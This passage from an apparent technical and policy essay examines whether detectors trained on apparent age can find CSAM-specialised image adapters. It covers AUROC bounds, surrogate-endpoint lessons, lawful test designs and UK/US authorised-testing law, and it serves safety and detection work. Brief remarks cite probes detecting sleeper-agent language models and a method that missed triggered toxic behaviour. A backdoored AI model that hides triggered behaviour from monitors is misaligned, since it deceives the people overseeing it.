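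Xiao adapts the idea to detectors, calling an evaluation criterion-contaminated if the detector's score rises with some chosen surface statistic, the evaluation's proxy label C is positively correlated with that statistic, and C sometimes differs from the target B. This is very broad. If the chosen statistic is the detector's own weighted sum, the definition covers almost any proxy-trained detector that works on its proxy, including the one trained on apparent age. A developer whose evaluation meets it therefore learns that the target result could differ from the proxy result, but not by how much or in which direction.

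### A perfect proxy ranking is compatible with any target AUROC

Xiao proves that the difference can be as large as possible. The proof keeps the items, their scores and the proxy labels fixed, and changes only the target:

1. Spread the items' scores evenly between 0 and 1, and let an item have C exactly when its score is above 0.5. The AUROC for C is 1.
2. Pick any number a that is at least 0 and less than 1. For each item, regardless of its score, make B the same as C with probability a and the opposite of C otherwise.
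3. Half the items now have B. A share a of them score in the upper half, and the remaining 1 − a score in the lower half. For items without B, the shares are the other way round.
4. Draw one item with B and one without. The first is in the upper half and the second in the lower half with probability a², and then the item with B scores higher. Both are in the same half with probability 2a(1 − a), and then each is equally likely to score higher. Otherwise, the item with B scores lower.

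The AUROC for B is therefore

a² + ½ × 2a(1 − a) = a.

With a = 0.2, the AUROC for B is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2. With a = 0, every item with B scores below every item without it. The AUROC can also be 1 for a target that differs from the proxy. If an item has B exactly when its score is above 0.75, B and C differ on a quarter of the items, but the ranking is perfect for both.

A detector can do well on the proxy and fail on a rare target even when the target, unlike this one, can't be the opposite of the proxy. CSAM is such a target because it always involves a child. In the earlier example of 10,000 adapters, 200 depict children and four of those are specialised for CSAM. Suppose an age detector scores the 196 lawful child adapters highest and the four CSAM adapters lowest. Its AUROC is 196/200, or 0.98, for children and 0 for CSAM. If the developer had tested it without any CSAM adapters, its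 AUROC for children would have been 1.

### When disagreements are unrelated to the score

The relation is much simpler if the proxy and target disagree at random. Suppose each label applies to half the items, and the two agree on a share p of them. Their correlation is r = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so p = (1 + r)/2. If the score ranks the proxy perfectly and the disagreements are independent of the score, this is the construction above with a = p. The target AUROC is therefore

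(1 + r)/2.

With a correlation of 0.6, the labels agree on 80% of items and the target AUROC is 0.8. With a correlation of 0, the target AUROC is 0.5.

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, give a more general formula for learning from mislabelled examples. It also covers imperfect detectors and labels that apply to different numbers of items. With the proxy in the role of the correct label, it becomes

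target AUROC = (1 − α − β) × proxy AUROC + (α + β)/2.

Here α is the share of target items that lack the proxy, and β is the share of non-target items that have it. If both are 0.2, a proxy AUROC of 0.95 gives a target AUROC of 0.77.

In the adapter example, α is 0 because every CSAM adapter involves children, and β is 196/9,996, or about 0.02. A perfect age detector would then have an AUROC of 0.99 for CSAM, which matches the direct count. But the formula assumes that the four CSAM adapters score like the other child adapters, and nobody can check that using only harmless adapters. When the CSAM adapters scored lowest, the actual AUROC was 0.

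### A condition that restores the guarantee

Xiao also gives a condition under which a good proxy result guarantees a good target result. The condition uses total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of scores. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

If the scores of target positives and proxy positives differ by at most e₁ on this measure, and the scores of target negatives and proxy negatives differ by at most e₂, then the two AUROCs differ by at most e₁ + e₂. An AUROC is an average over pairs of one positive and one negative, and each pair contributes between 0 and 1. Replacing the proxy positives with target positives therefore changes the average by at most e₁, and replacing the negatives changes it by at most e₂ more.

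If e₁ is 0.05 and e₂ is 0.02, the proxy and target AUROCs differ by at most 0.07, so a detector with a proxy AUROC of 0.95 has a target AUROC of at least 0.88. The same distances limit how much the true-positive and false-positive rates can differ at any threshold. A detector that finds 90% of proxy positives will find at least 85% of target positives, and a false-positive rate of 1% on the proxy will be at most 3% on the target.

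In the adapter example, e₂ is easy to limit. The target negatives are the 9,800 adapters without children plus the 196 lawful ones with children, and adding 2% of new items can't move the distribution by more than 0.02. It is harder to limit e₁, the distance between the scores of CSAM adapters and those of child adapters in general. When the CSAM adapters scored lowest, e₁ was 0.98, and the condition guaranteed nothing. Measuring e₁ requires scores from real CSAM adapters, and anyone with enough of those could calculate the target AUROC directly.

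The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example where B starts at a score of 0.75 and C at 0.5, e₁ is 0.5 and e₂ is about 0.33. The condition would allow a difference of 0.83, but both AUROCs are 1.

### The domain-adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied a related problem, in which a developer has labelled examples from one population, the source, and wants to classify another, the target. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from current users' email and then serves a new user. For any classifier h in the class the developer is choosing from, such as all linear classifiers, they prove that

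target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ,

plus an allowance for sampling that shrinks as the samples grow.

The source error is the share of source items that h gets wrong, which the developer can measure. The second term, ½d, measures how much the two populations differ for classifiers in this class. It is the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in the class, between how often the pair disagrees on source items and how often it disagrees on target items. Calculating d exactly is usually impractical, but a developer can approximate it without labels by training a classifier to tell source items from target items. The more accurate that classifier is, the more the populations differ.

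The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single classifier in the class can achieve. The proof compares h with h*, the classifier that achieves this minimum. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree on the target. That disagreement rate is at most ½d higher than their disagreement rate on the source. They can disagree on the source only when at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. If the source error of h is 0.04, ½d is 0.10 and λ is 0.06, the target error of h is therefore at most 0.20.

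Estimating λ requires target labels, because λ includes the error of h* on the target. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough target labels to measure λ accurately wouldn't need to adapt a source classifier. In their experiments on product reviews, they treated λ as negligible, which was reasonable because words of praise mean much the same in a book review and a review of kitchen equipment. With proxy supervision, the meaning of the label changes. Even if the source and target contain exactly the same items, every classifier must be wrong about one of the labels wherever C and B differ, so λ is at least the share of items on which they differ.

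A simpler bound in the same paper covers this case. When the population stays the same, the target error is at most the source error plus the share of items on which the labels differ. Suppose the failed age detector flags the 196 lawful child adapters and misses the four CSAM ones. It makes four errors about age in 10,000 adapters, and the labels differ on 196, so the bound is 2%. The true error rate for CSAM is also 2%, from 196 false alarms and four misses. The bound holds even though the detector misses every harmful adapter. Flagging nothing at all would give an error rate of only 0.04%. A limit on total error is therefore weak evidence that a detector can find a rare target, and the theorem places no limit on AUROC.

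Later research hasn't removed the need for information about the target labels. *ODD* (2025) uses unlabelled target examples to estimate how well a classifier will do, but its general bound still includes λ. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that methods using labelled source examples and unlabelled target ones can't guarantee success unless the two populations are similar and some classifier in the class does well on both. This holds even if identical items always have the same labels in both populations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this is because two target problems can fit the same source data and still need different classifiers.

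Xiao's proof shows that a proxy AUROC, however high, doesn't by itself guarantee any minimum target AUROC. It doesn't show that transfer fails or is likely to fail, because it doesn't assign probabilities to the different targets it constructs. In practice, Anthropic's probe transferred almost perfectly to sleeper agents, while TRACE ranked models with triggered toxic behaviour worse than chance. A developer who expects transfer therefore needs either target labels or an independent reason to think that target items will score like proxy items.

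## The evidence needed before relying on a proxy-trained detector

A high AUROC on the proxy doesn't guarantee any minimum AUROC on the target, so a developer needs other evidence before relying on a proxy-trained detector. Much of it can come from lawful material. The table lists five tests for an adapter detector trained on apparent age, from weakest to strongest. We propose this order; it is not an established standard.

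| Test | Claim that a failure would refute |
|---|---|
| Adapters trained on a new collection of faces | The detector recognises apparent age outside its training collection |
| Children wearing glasses against adults wearing glasses | The trace of age survives when the pictures have a second property |
| Lawful material close to the target | The trace of age survives alongside sexual content |
| Blind scoring of real CSAM adapters by an authorised body | The detector finds the target |
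| Monitored use with human review | The detector works on what people actually upload |

The later tests cost more and need more cooperation, so a developer should normally stop at the first failure and fix the detector.

### Designing the five tests

For the test on new faces, the developer keeps the detector unchanged and scores adapters trained on another collection with recorded ages. The collection should include full-length portraits, drawings and groups as well as close-ups. Some of the adapters should come from people outside the team who use their own software and settings. The developer should report both the AUROC and the number of child adapters that score above the planned threshold, because a detector can rank adapters correctly and still flag none of the child adapters.

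In the glasses test, the detector again learns only from age. The test compares children wearing glasses with adults wearing glasses, so age is the main difference between the groups. If the comparison images were landscapes, the detector could succeed just by recognising faces. If they showed adults without glasses, the result would mix the effect of glasses with the effect of age.

The developer should also score adapters for children and adults without glasses, to measure how much glasses change the scores. Suppose child adapters average 0.90 without glasses and 0.55 with them, while adult adapters average 0.05 and 0.10. The detector would still rank nearly all child adapters above adult ones, but a threshold of 0.7 would miss most adapters for children with glasses.

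Glasses change the picture only a little because they are small and leave most of the face visible. Costumes, unusual poses and hidden faces would be harder tests. If the detector's scores fall as the second property takes up more of the picture, the developer should expect it to do poorly on a target that often shows no face.

The third test adds sexual content, using only adults well above the age boundary. A developer could train a detector to distinguish ordinary pictures of people in their thirties from those of people over sixty, then score adapters trained on adult pornography of the same two age groups. This tests the training method rather than the child detector itself, but it is the closest lawful check on whether an age signal learned from ordinary pictures still works when the content is sexual.

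Using younger-looking performers would bring the test closer to the target but could be unlawful. Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence of possessing realistic pornographic images in which a participant is pretending to be under 16, though the offence had not come into force by August 2026.

Adult material also raises questions of consent. Suriyakumar and colleagues used Thorn's screening software to remove suspected CSAM from their adult datasets, but acknowledged that intimate images shared without consent might remain. They planned to delete the datasets, and the adapters trained on adult content, when they published. A developer repeating this work should use pictures of people with documented ages who consented to research use. Adapters trained on these pictures would also show how often the child detector wrongly flags adult pornography, and adapters trained on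 lawful images of children would show how often it wrongly flags those.

For the blind test, the developer trains on the proxy alone, then fixes the detector, the threshold and a pass mark. Publishing a digital fingerprint of the detector file beforehand would let others check that nobody changed it. The authorised body mixes its CSAM adapters with adult-pornography adapters and lawful adapters of children, and gives the files neutral names. Its staff record every score before matching scores to labels. They also run a classifier that uses only update sizes, to check whether size alone can tell the adapters apart. They release counts, grouped by maker where the maker is known.

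The body should hold some adapters back, because a developer who fails, revises the detector and tries again on the same files begins to use the results to guide the design. After a few rounds, a good score may reflect how well the detector fits those files more than how well it would detect a new CSAM adapter.

Monitored use is the best way to measure false alarms, because it covers real uploads. Reviewers can't safely run a suspicious adapter, so they would have to examine its description, sample pictures and uploader, and refer serious cases to an authorised body. Monitoring is much worse at revealing misses. If the detector gave low scores to five harmful adapters in a collection of about 63,000, a random check of 1,000 unflagged adapters would have only about an 8% chance of including any of them.

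A platform can learn more about what its detector misses from harmful adapters that police, hotlines or users find independently. If it keeps the detector's scores, it can look up how the detector rated those adapters at upload. These cases aren't a random sample, since they exclude harmful adapters that nobody found.

### Why one successful pair can't validate a method

Medicine has long faced a similar problem. Trials that measure deaths or strokes are slow, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure, that they expect to predict those outcomes.

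The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed that relying on a proxy can be dangerous. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress them. The researchers enrolled patients whose irregular beats had already responded to a drug, then gave some that drug and others a placebo. By 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

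In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for a surrogate. If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome, then

P(T given S and Z) = P(T given S).

Once you know the surrogate result, also knowing which treatment the patient received should not help you predict the outcome. The heart drugs violated this condition because they affected survival in ways that suppressing irregular beats didn't capture.

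For detectors, Z is the choice of detector, S its proxy result and T its target result. The criterion would require any two detectors with the same proxy result to have the same expected result on the target. Tests by Suriyakumar and colleagues give reason to doubt this. Raw weights matched Gaussian probing at separating public adult adapters from ordinary ones but did much worse on CSAM adapters. This shows that equal performance on a lawful task needn't mean equal performance on the target, although the comparison didn't test proxy supervision.

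A single trial can rarely establish Prentice's criterion, because failing to find a remaining treatment effect doesn't prove there is none. Statisticians therefore began comparing many trials. Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues set out a method for this in *The Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Meta-Analyses of Randomized Experiments* (2000). They estimated the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome in each trial, then checked how well the first predicted the second across trials.

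Daniel Sargent and colleagues applied this approach to colon cancer in 2005, using data on 20,898 patients from 18 trials. A treatment's effect on survival without recurrence at three years predicted its effect on overall survival at five years well. That result supports using the surrogate for similar treatments of colon cancer, but not for every cancer.

Training a detector on one proxy and testing it on one target is like running a single trial. Success might mean that the method works, or that this target was easy to detect. Anthropic's sleeper agents were easy targets, since even some probes trained on unrelated questions could detect them.

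An equivalent study for adapter detectors would work as follows:

1. Before training anything, choose about 20 pairs in which the target combines the proxy with something else, such as dogs and dogs in snow, or cars and drawings of cars.
2. Train a detector for each pair on the proxy alone, using the same procedure and the same rule for setting the threshold.
3. Measure its AUROC on a new source of the proxy, and its AUROC and recall on the target. Use negatives that share the added property, such as cats in snow.
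4. Leave out each pair in turn, and predict its target result from its proxy result and the other pairs.

Step 4 is to estimate how accurately a developer could have predicted a result that nobody had measured, as someone with an age detector and no CSAM adapters would have to do. Suppose the target AUROCs average 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between pairs, and the proxy results don't help to predict them. With 20 pairs, a rough 95% prediction interval for the next pair runs from 0.64 to 1. With five pairs, it runs from 0.55 to 1. With one pair, there is no way to estimate the variation. The interval would be narrower if better proxy results reliably went with better target results.

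The study is feasible because, at 200 adapters per pair, it would need 4,000 adapters, fewer than Africa and colleagues trained for their paper. The developers would have to publish the failures along with the successes, since any method would look reliable if they reported only the pairs that worked.

The prediction would still apply only to pairs like those in the study. If the study added only harmless properties, such as snow, the developer would have to assume that sexual content affects adapters in a similar way. Including some lawful sexual content would reduce how much the developer has to assume. The developer would still need to test on the target, but the study would help them choose which detectors to test.

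### How much a perfect result can rule out

Suppose a detector misses a share m of harmful adapters. The chance that it catches all of n independent ones is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of m that makes this chance 5%, which is

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Harmful adapters tested, with none missed | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 18 | 15% |
| 34 | 8% |
| 74 | 4% |
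| 299 | 1% |

The first three rows use the numbers of real CSAM adapters available for Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev. A detector that misses 15% of harmful adapters would still catch all 18 in a sample of 18 about one time in 20. The three samples can't be pooled to get a bound for 126 adapters, because each base model has its own detector. The bounds also rise quickly when the detector misses some adapters. With three misses among 34, the measured miss rate is 9%, but the upper bound is 21%.

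These calculations assume that one fixed detector scored independent cases, and cross-validation doesn't meet that condition. The five-fold tests by Suriyakumar and colleagues used five different classifiers, and a platform wouldn't necessarily use any of them. Any two of the classifiers shared three-quarters of their training data, so both could score well for the same accidental reason.

Related adapters weaken the bounds further. Suppose the 74 FLUX.1-dev adapters came from ten makers, and the detector either caught all of a maker's adapters or missed them all. The sample would contain only ten independent cases, and the bound would rise from 4% to 26%. The authorised body should therefore group its counts by maker.

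The same formula applies to false alarms. The age detector gave no confident label to any of the 627 harmless adapters, so its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.48%. At that rate, it would falsely flag about 300 of the 63,288 public adapters that Africa and colleagues surveyed.

Whether 300 is too many depends on how many flags are correct. Suppose the collection contains 100 harmful adapters and the detector finds 95 of them. Both numbers are hypothetical, and nobody has measured how many CSAM adapters the age detector would find at any threshold.

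| False-alarm rate | False flags | Share of all flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 63 | 60% |
| 0.48% | 301 | 24% |
| 1% | 632 | 13% |
| 4.21% | 2,660 | 3% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.48%, about one flag in four would be correct. The last row uses the rate at which Gaussian probing flagged ordinary FLUX.1-dev adapters as CSAM. If only ten adapters in the collection were harmful, even the 0.48% rate would produce about 30 false flags for every correct one.

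A bound also applies only to the population the test cases were randomly sampled from. The 627 harmless adapters did not include the hardest cases, so the true false-alarm rate on a public platform could be well above 0.48%. The CSAM adapters aren't a random sample of harmful ones either, because authorised bodies can hold only adapters that someone has found.

A platform can estimate the detector's false-alarm rate precisely by scoring a random sample of its own uploads. If 3,000 uploads produce no false alarms, the upper bound on that rate is 0.1%. Nobody can draw a random sample of harmful adapters, so the miss rate will remain much less certain.

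### Who may lawfully test on the target

The British bill on authorised testing that AISI had described became law on 29 April 2026 as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

Section 111 of the Act, in force since 29 June, lets the government create a legal defence for people it authorises to test technology. The defence will exist only once ministers make regulations and get Parliament's approval, which they don't appear to have done by early December 2026.

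Under the system described in the Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the government would choose the testers and could attach conditions, charge fees and suspend or withdraw permission. Breaking a condition could be an offence punishable by a fine. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* names technology companies and child-safety charities as the expected testers. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), a minister promises strict safeguards and oversight. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) describes plans for a group to protect the data, prevent leaks and support researchers who may find the work distressing.

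The defence matters for adapter detectors because the Act also makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to possess a model optimised to create CSAM. Such models weren't previously illegal in the UK, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Under the planned regulations, authorised organisations could possess them for purposes such as testing the models' capabilities.

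The Act covers testing technology to find out whether someone made or adapted it to create prohibited material, which seems to include scoring a suspect adapter. It less clearly covers a blind test, because the authorised body already knows which adapters are harmful and wants to learn about the detector. The Act also covers activities "in connection with" testing, which might include blind tests, but the regulations should make this clear.

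The wording less clearly covers testing an image classifier on real abuse pictures, since a classifier doesn't create images. Developers of these classifiers still need to go through a hotline or the police. British police have a database of millions of known abuse files. Gutfeter and colleagues' arrangement with the hotline Dyżurnet could serve as a model.

American law offers less protection. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, September 2025) reported that no federal law protected companies or researchers who test whether models can generate CSAM. Arkansas had exempted such testing from its own law, but state exemptions don't protect anyone from federal prosecution. Congress doesn't appear to have passed a federal exemption since.

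Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Mithani that a narrow safe-harbour law would help most. The Justice Department could instead adopt a policy of not prosecuting good-faith testing, as it did for computer-security research in 2022, but a later administration could reverse it. Private agreements with individual companies are also possible but would be hard to extend to a whole industry. Offenders might pose as safety researchers to use any safe harbour, so Pfefferkorn suggests limiting it to a company's employees and contractors.

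One of two Senate bills on related problems would encourage companies to remove CSAM from AI training data, protect those that follow its guidelines in good faith, and fund research on automated detection, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training*. Its protections concern cleaning data rather than testing a detector on abuse material.

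The other bill would limit the liability of cloud companies that store CSAM for law enforcement, according to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025). This could help police keep a test collection, but the bill's summary doesn't mention testing detectors. The Senate passed the bill on 20 May 2026, and the House received it the next day but took no further action, according to Congress Docket's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025). Bills that haven't become law lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027.

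For now, an American developer has to work through law enforcement or the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children to test a detector on the real material. Thorn depends on authorised partners to evaluate its detectors, and David Rust-Smith, an engineer there, told Mithani that waiting for their feedback slows development. Keeping the material secure makes this delay necessary, which is a good reason for developers to first find as many faults as possible with tests they can lawfully run themselves.

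### Matching the evidence to the use

Africa and colleagues suggest using the detector's confidence to decide which adapters people should review first. This use requires the least evidence because a person still makes each decision. Suppose 100 of 63,288 adapters are harmful and reviewers can examine 1,000. If they chose at random, they would expect to find one or two harmful adapters. A detector that placed even ten in its top 1,000 would be a large improvement.

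For this use, I'd accept a detector that passed the three tests on lawful material. It could still put harmful adapters near the bottom of the queue, as TRACE would have done with triggered toxic behaviour, so the platform should reserve part of its reviewers' time for adapters chosen at random or reported by users.

Blocking uploads automatically requires much more evidence, because uploaders bear the consequences of mistakes. If a platform receives 100,000 harmless uploads a month, a false-alarm rate of 0.48% would block 480 of them. The platform needs to measure the false-alarm rate on its own uploads at the threshold it will use, with separate figures for adult material and lawful adapters of children. It also needs a blind test showing that the detector finds the target, because without one it might block hundreds of harmless files and no harmful ones.

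People whose files are blocked need a way to appeal. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn that automated filtering can become censorship without clear policies and human oversight. Holding an upload until someone reviews it would do less harm than removing it permanently. A platform also shouldn't treat a flag as proof that the uploader committed a crime.

A claim that a platform is safe requires the most evidence, because it depends on the harmful adapters that the detector misses. Rules requiring detection can't supply that evidence. Under British rules announced in November 2026, large platforms must use tools to find previously unseen CSAM in publicly shared content, starting in February 2027 if Parliament approves (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*). A platform could run such a tool and still miss much of the material.

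To show that an adapter detector misses no more than 1% of the target, an authorised body would need to test it on at least 299 independent CSAM adapters for each base model, and the detector would have to catch them all. The largest sample so far has 74. The age detector built by Africa and colleagues also can't detect adapters that change no attention layers. If these make up a fifth of harmful adapters, as in their survey, the detector can find at most about 80% of the target.

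Suriyakumar and colleagues define their target as adapters trained directly on CSAM, which excludes cases where someone combines several adapters, each harmless alone, to produce abuse images. People who make these adapters may also change their methods once they learn that a platform uses a detector, so an old test result can stop applying.

A narrower claim would be easier to support. If an age-trained detector caught all 34 SDXL adapters in a blind test, and those adapters were independent and typical, the platform could say with 95% confidence that the detector misses no more than 8% of the directly trained SDXL adapters it can read.
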